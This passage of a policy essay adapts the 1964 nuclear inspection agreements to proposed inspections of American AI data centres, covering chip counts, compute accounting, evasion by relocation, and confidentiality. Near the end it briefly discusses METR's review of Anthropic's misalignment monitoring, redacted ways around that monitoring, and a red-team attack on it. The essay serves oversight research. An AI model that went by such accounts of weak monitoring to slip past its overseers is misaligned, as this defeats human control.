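The clearest dispute over unequal coverage came before the November rule. The Diffusion Rule would have let 18 allies and partners import advanced chips without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among them, and in January 2025 the European Commission objected to restrictions on the others. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which Morrison Foerster says had drawn protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Those protests may have contributed to the decision, but a new administration had also taken office in the meantime. The Commission's complaint was that Washington treated some member states worse than others, such as Poland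 worse than Germany, and inspections of data centres in the United States would not have helped either country.

Unequal choice is easier to find in the rules than in governments' statements. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) says the November rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, but this is a journalist's description rather than a government's. Malaysia's government, for example, was still seeking clarification from Washington on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the Americans had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

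None of these officials made Bhabha's argument about unequal stakes. Chinese officials would have the best grounds for it, since the rules are mainly meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with AI. The immediate question for Malaysia and Brazil is whether they can get the chips.

The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that recipients think the system is fair. The November rule was less than three weeks old when Anwar ordered his assessment, and BIS is accepting comments until January. India could oppose the nuclear rules in 1960 at a conference where it had a vote, but other countries have no vote on American export rules. Dependence on American companies also discourages protest. Anwar told parliament that he did not expect the conditions on those companies to become a problem, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

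## What an offer to inspect American AI data centres would contain

The 1964 agreement on Yankee and three federal reactors settled what the United States promised, which plants the promise covered, who would check it, where inspectors could go, what they could publish and how either side could leave. An American offer on AI data centres would have to settle the same things, but some of the nuclear terms would not work for AI. Governments have not agreed on what inspectors of AI should look for, whereas the IAEA's members had agreed on this for reactors by 1964.

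### The promise

The obvious promise to copy is not to further any military purpose. Inspectors would find this very hard to check, since the same chips can sort medical scans and intercepted messages on the same day. The promise would also go further than the United States asks of others, because American rules allow the Emirati armed forces to receive AI chips.

Researchers have proposed promises about the computing itself. The simplest is that declared chips will stay at a declared site. Another is a limit on the size of a training run, the long calculation that produces a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny. The Machine Intelligence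 Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, proposed much lower limits in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations and ban them from 10^24. A government making an offer would have to choose among these limits, which serve different purposes and differ by up to a factor of ten thousand.

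A promise could also concern the models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. A promise could also concern how a company divides its computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that goes from using 66 per cent of its computing to make its models more capable to using 20 per cent, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers.

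Even a perfectly verified promise might miss its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that showing a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train does not show that it is safe. That is a reason to start with a modest promise that the declared chips will stay where they are and the operator will keep a complete record of what they do. Such a promise would reveal little about safety, but it resembles the reports, customer checks and visits that the United States could reasonably ask for at home and abroad.

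### A laboratory and a company

The closest counterpart to the Brookhaven reactors is a government research computer. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, now has a supercomputer called Aurora with about 60,000 graphics processors, the type of chip also used to train AI models. The Department of Energy owns Aurora, so the government could agree to inspection without needing a private owner's consent. Outside scientists apply for time on it, mostly for work they mean to publish, so there would be fewer secrets for an inspector to see. Some of the department's other supercomputers simulate nuclear weapons, and the department would leave those out of the offer.

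Argonne, like Brookhaven, would be an easy site to inspect but not the one that worries other governments. Inspectors could learn to count chips and read job records there, but much of the computing would be for physics and climate science. The counterpart of Yankee is a commercial site with 100,000 or more chips where a company trains its leading models. It holds the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it.

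Consent would also be harder to obtain than at Rowe. Yankee was private, but a single company owned and ran it, and it needed a federal licence to operate. The government also owned the fuel, because until August 1964 American law barred private ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium, and power companies leased what they used. At a data centre, one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train its models or to serve customers who have been promised confidentiality. The federal government owns none of this and does not license the site.

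An agreement between Washington and foreign inspectors therefore would not guarantee them entry. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. A new law could provide for inspections, but a contract with a willing owner would be quicker. The main tenant would have to sign too, since it controls the records of what the chips do. Belfield suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. That would give companies a strong reason to agree, but it would turn a voluntary offer into something close to a licence.

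A company that volunteered might also ask why its competitors had not. The IAEA dealt with a similar complaint in the 1980s by moving from one American fuel factory to the next. A contract could likewise promise the first company that inspectors would move to a competitor after two years.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could begin counting chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, describes visits in which inspectors count the chips at a data centre and install security cameras to make sure none leave. These visits require physical access but no new technology.

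They would not have to look at every chip. Suppose the operator declares 100,000 chips, with a serial number and a position for each, and 1 per cent of them are missing. Inspectors choose 300 positions at random and open those servers. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip where it should be, so the chance that all 300 do is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors making 300 checks would find at least one gap about 95 per cent of the time. The same number of checks would work about as well at a site with a million chips if 1 per cent were missing there too. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would find a gap only about 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. The operator would care about the extra checks because opening a server may interrupt its work.

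The inspectors would have to choose the positions on the spot, because otherwise the operator could fill the gaps before they arrived. They would also need some assurance that a chip was the one on the list, since anyone can move a label. A chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The same key could make some visits unnecessary by letting a nearby server check the chip's location. If the chip answers the server's signal very quickly, it must be close by, because no signal travels faster than light. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so today's chips probably need better protection first.

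To find undeclared chips, which a count of declared ones would miss, inspectors could compare the operator's list with the manufacturers' sales records, much as American inspectors in the 1960s compared a country's reports with its suppliers' shipping papers. The chip industry's concentration would help. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear export rules control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further, with a global registry of chips.

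### Checking what the chips did

At Yankee, inspectors learned most of what they wanted to know by counting the fuel and sealing the reactor. Inspectors who counted every chip in a data centre would learn very little about how the chips had been used, because a chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is about two-fifths of the top speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take:

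100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If inspectors came twice a year, the operator could start such a run after one visit and finish it within a month, well before the next. Inspectors would find every chip in place both times. Two visits a year made sense at Piqua because the plutonium stayed in the fuel until someone removed it. But a training run leaves nothing behind in the chips, and the file it produces may have been moved elsewhere before inspectors return.

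Even 10^26 operations is now more than many leading models need. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were more capable than anything before them. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" and mentions a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. At the imaginary site, a run of 10^25 operations would take three days, and a run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take seven hours.

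backslashN thought this was really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since smaller and less closely watched sites could soon train dangerous models. That seems right for agreements that limit the size of a single run. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to the post noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26. Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it for experiments and for running AI researchers as well as for final training runs, so an inspector who knew how a company used all its chips would learn a lot even if no single run was very large.

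Baker and colleagues divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work the operator declares is what it claims to be, and that no large amount of computing has gone undeclared. The second part resembles the accounts at West Valley, with chip-hours in place of plutonium:

Unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − (declared work + idle time)

The imaginary site has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 69 million of them, so hiding it would require a false explanation for nearly everything the site did. A run of 10^25 would use about 7 million. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the chip-hours every month, or more than 99 per cent for a run of 10^24.

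They would also need a way to tell whether the operator's explanations were true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible methods by how close they are to use. The table uses those ratings for records, power meters, classification and built-in meters, Scher and Thiergart for chip counts, and Baker and colleagues for the rest.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
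|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | Ready, if the owner gives access |
| Billing and job records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Ready, but confined to one provider |
| Power meters | How hard the whole site is working | Ready for rough estimates |
| Software that classifies work | Whether chips are probably training a model | Ready only if the operator cooperates |
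| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Whether staff know of a breach | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether a job was what the operator declared | Needs research and a computer both sides trust |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether chips did only the declared work | Needs research; suitable devices may not exist |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Up to four years of research, then about four to spread |

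The methods that are ready mostly depend on an honest operator. In tests Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised training as something else. Power meters have a similar weakness, because an operator could pass training off as a climate simulation, which can also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks.

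Progress on the harder methods has been slow. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of a tamper-resistant monitoring device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still said that all devices that meter computation at the chip needed research. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no hardware can resist a determined government forever. IAEA inspectors relied on the same idea when they sealed the reactor at Yankee.

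Limiting the connections between chips could serve as something like a seal for a data centre. Training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while a chip that answers questions sends and receives only a little text. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently join in a large training run, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This would suit a site set aside for serving customers, but a company would be unlikely to accept it at the site where it trains its models.

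### Work that moves elsewhere

A company could avoid the inspectors without deceiving them by copying its code and data to another data centre and starting the training run there. It could also split the run between sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have as many chips as the imaginary large one, although they would lose some time sending data to each other. At the inspected site, the inspectors would still find every chip in place and an accurate record of harmless work.

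The 1964 agreement had a stricter rule on substitution, because the United States had to submit other plutonium in exchange for any it withdrew from inspection. When computing work moves out of an inspected data centre, nobody has to open an equal number of chips elsewhere or report the move. The inspectors still have access to the same chips, but not to the work that moved, which matters more.

Negotiators could write a substitution rule for chips, since operators regularly replace old or broken ones. The rule could require operators to report each exchange and keep the site's total processing performance the same, so about 430 of Nvidia's B200 chips could replace 1,000 H100s. A substitution rule for computing jobs would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would first have to discover that a job had moved.

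The alternative is to inspect a company's records for all its sites. In the plan by Dean and Larsen, a developer logs every piece of work on every chip it uses, including who ran it and which model or code it involved. The developer sorts the work into categories, publishes a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and lets an outside auditor check them. In the report, it also describes 30 projects chosen at random from the work that it says does not make its models more capable. If a tenth of that work were in fact capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

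The plan's designers do not think its basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. One of their main worries is that the company could use computing from elsewhere and leave it out of the log. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. For a developer with a million chips like those in the example, that is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 48 days. Inspectors would have faced the same difficulty at the Barnwell reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error would also have been a large quantity.

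Anthropic has already published some figures on how it divides its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But company-wide inspection is a far larger offer than access to one site, and even that would leave out other companies. The work could move to many other places in the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the country has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, measured by the performance of large groups of chips.

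### Who would inspect, and how often

In 1964 the United States could invite the IAEA, which already had rules, a budget and inspectors. Belfield has proposed a similar agency for AI, which would grow out of the government institutes that test AI models in Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries. The institutes would first test models together, then agree on safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Trial inspections of data centres would come last, and the process might take decades.

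The United States could reverse this order by inviting a small team of inspectors before the agency existed. If the inspectors were American officials, the inspection would be a domestic audit. A team from the existing institutes would have the right skills but would come mostly from rich allies. Of the five countries that BIS brought under its licence requirement in November 2026, only Singapore is on Belfield's list of countries with such institutes. If the offer is meant for governments subject to American conditions, some of the inspectors should come from countries like Malaysia and Brazil.

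The MIRI draft treaty has the strictest access terms. It would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, from any building that inspectors do not monitor. A volunteer would be unlikely to accept that. The calculation above suggests that inspectors can count chips through occasional visits if cameras cover the exits in between, but that they need continuous records to check how the chips are used. Belfield describes one way to check use, in which an auditor sends a small mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns only whether it is in use.

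The agreement could also list the rooms that inspectors may enter, as the annex for Brookhaven did. They would need access to the machine halls, the loading dock and the store of spare chips, but not to the offices where engineers work on the models.

### What outsiders may publish

Confidentiality matters more at a data centre than it did at Yankee, because model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves nothing missing from the inventory as a theft of plutonium would. Inspectors can count chips without going near the weights, but checking how the chips were used may require them to examine code, data or models. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on secured computers that show inspectors only whether the work matches its description. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

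A second problem is how much inspectors may tell the public. A useful precedent is Anthropic's dealings with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. The report concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR read the internal version.

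Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

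Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, though the review was unflattering. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR that the published evidence was too favourable, because they could not see the examples that showed it. One reason for the secrecy was that some of the missing material described ways around the monitoring, and publishing those could have weakened it further.

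The terms soon changed, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. It kept the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

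One gap between the private and public evidence was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report put the increase at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference is small, but it can matter if a company has tied its precautions to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

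In October METR had seen one document and published its review with nothing removed. In November it had seen far more, but much of its evidence stayed private. An agreement that gives inspectors deep access is likely to face the same conflict between access and publication, though two cases do not prove a rule. The agreement could guarantee inspectors the right to publish at least how many chips they checked, how many were missing and whether anyone refused them entry. It should also let them reveal whether important conclusions depended on removed material, as METR could in November. The 1964 agreement gave the IAEA no such right.

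### Leaving the agreement

The Yankee agreement's five-year term would be too long for a data centre, which would probably replace many of its chips in that time. Inspection methods would change too, so a two-year term, like that for most of the reactors in 1962, seems more realistic.

The owner should not be able to end the inspections on its own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If the federal government also signed, the contract could require the owner to give six months' notice, as in 1964. That would not bind the government, which would surely want a way to remove a site for national security reasons, like the one it obtained in 1977. It could at least promise to announce any removal publicly.

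The operator would also need to keep its records after the inspectors left. Otherwise it could give notice, wait six months and delete evidence of an earlier breach before anyone had finished examining it.

### The case for a limited offer, and the objections

A first offer that used only methods that are ready might look like this:

1. The government opens one of its research computers, and one company opens a site with about 100,000 chips.
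2. The operators promise to report every chip that leaves and to log all the work on those that stay.
3. Inspectors from several countries, including some that need American licences, count chips at short notice and install cameras at the exits.
4. They examine the logs continuously but have no access to model weights.
5. They publish the result of every count and disclose whether their conclusions depend on anything secret.
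6. The arrangement lasts two years, either government or inspectors can end it on six months' notice, and the operators keep the logs for a further period.

The best reason to make such an offer is that these methods need practice. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including voluntary ones by companies, and for experts to attack the proposed methods before anyone relies on them. The nuclear inspections of the 1960s apparently never included such a test. At a data centre, the operator could secretly remove 1,000 chips, or hide a training run among its ordinary work, and see how long the inspectors took to notice. A METR staff member did something similar at Anthropic, spending three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its AI systems and finding several new weaknesses.

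Delaying a pilot until the missing tools are finished is also risky. Ansari argues that governance through hardware is practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period may last about as long as the research needed to build those tools. If so, a delayed pilot might come too late to influence the chips' design.

The risk of espionage is the most serious objection to inspecting a commercial site. Scher and colleagues, who favour far more intrusive inspection, list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. Even an inspector who only counted chips would see how the company arranges and cools them, and a detailed log would show which projects receive the most computing. The government could reject individual inspectors, as it could in 1964, and the company could keep project names out of the log, but the more the company hid, the less the log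 would prove. The objection is much weaker for a public research computer.

Gyges accuses the METR arrangement of tokenism, and calls it so inadequate that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A critic could say the same of a pilot covering two data centres in a country with most of the world's AI computing power. The accusation would be fair if the government presented the pilot as proof that American companies face the conditions it imposes abroad, but less fair if it presented the pilot as a trial, said how many sites it had left out, and published the failures.

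The lack of an agreed standard is a problem mainly for larger promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An offer limited to claims that inspectors know how to check, such as whether a chip is in its rack, would largely avoid this objection, but it would leave out the question that worries Cotra most.

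AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectorate or of its Board, which could act on a breach. For two sites, an inspectorate would be easier to create than a Board, since the IAEA had only eleven inspectors for the whole world in 1965. If the inspectors of a pilot project found 1,000 chips missing in Virginia, they could tell the public and the governments that had sent them, but no international body would be responsible for deciding what to do.
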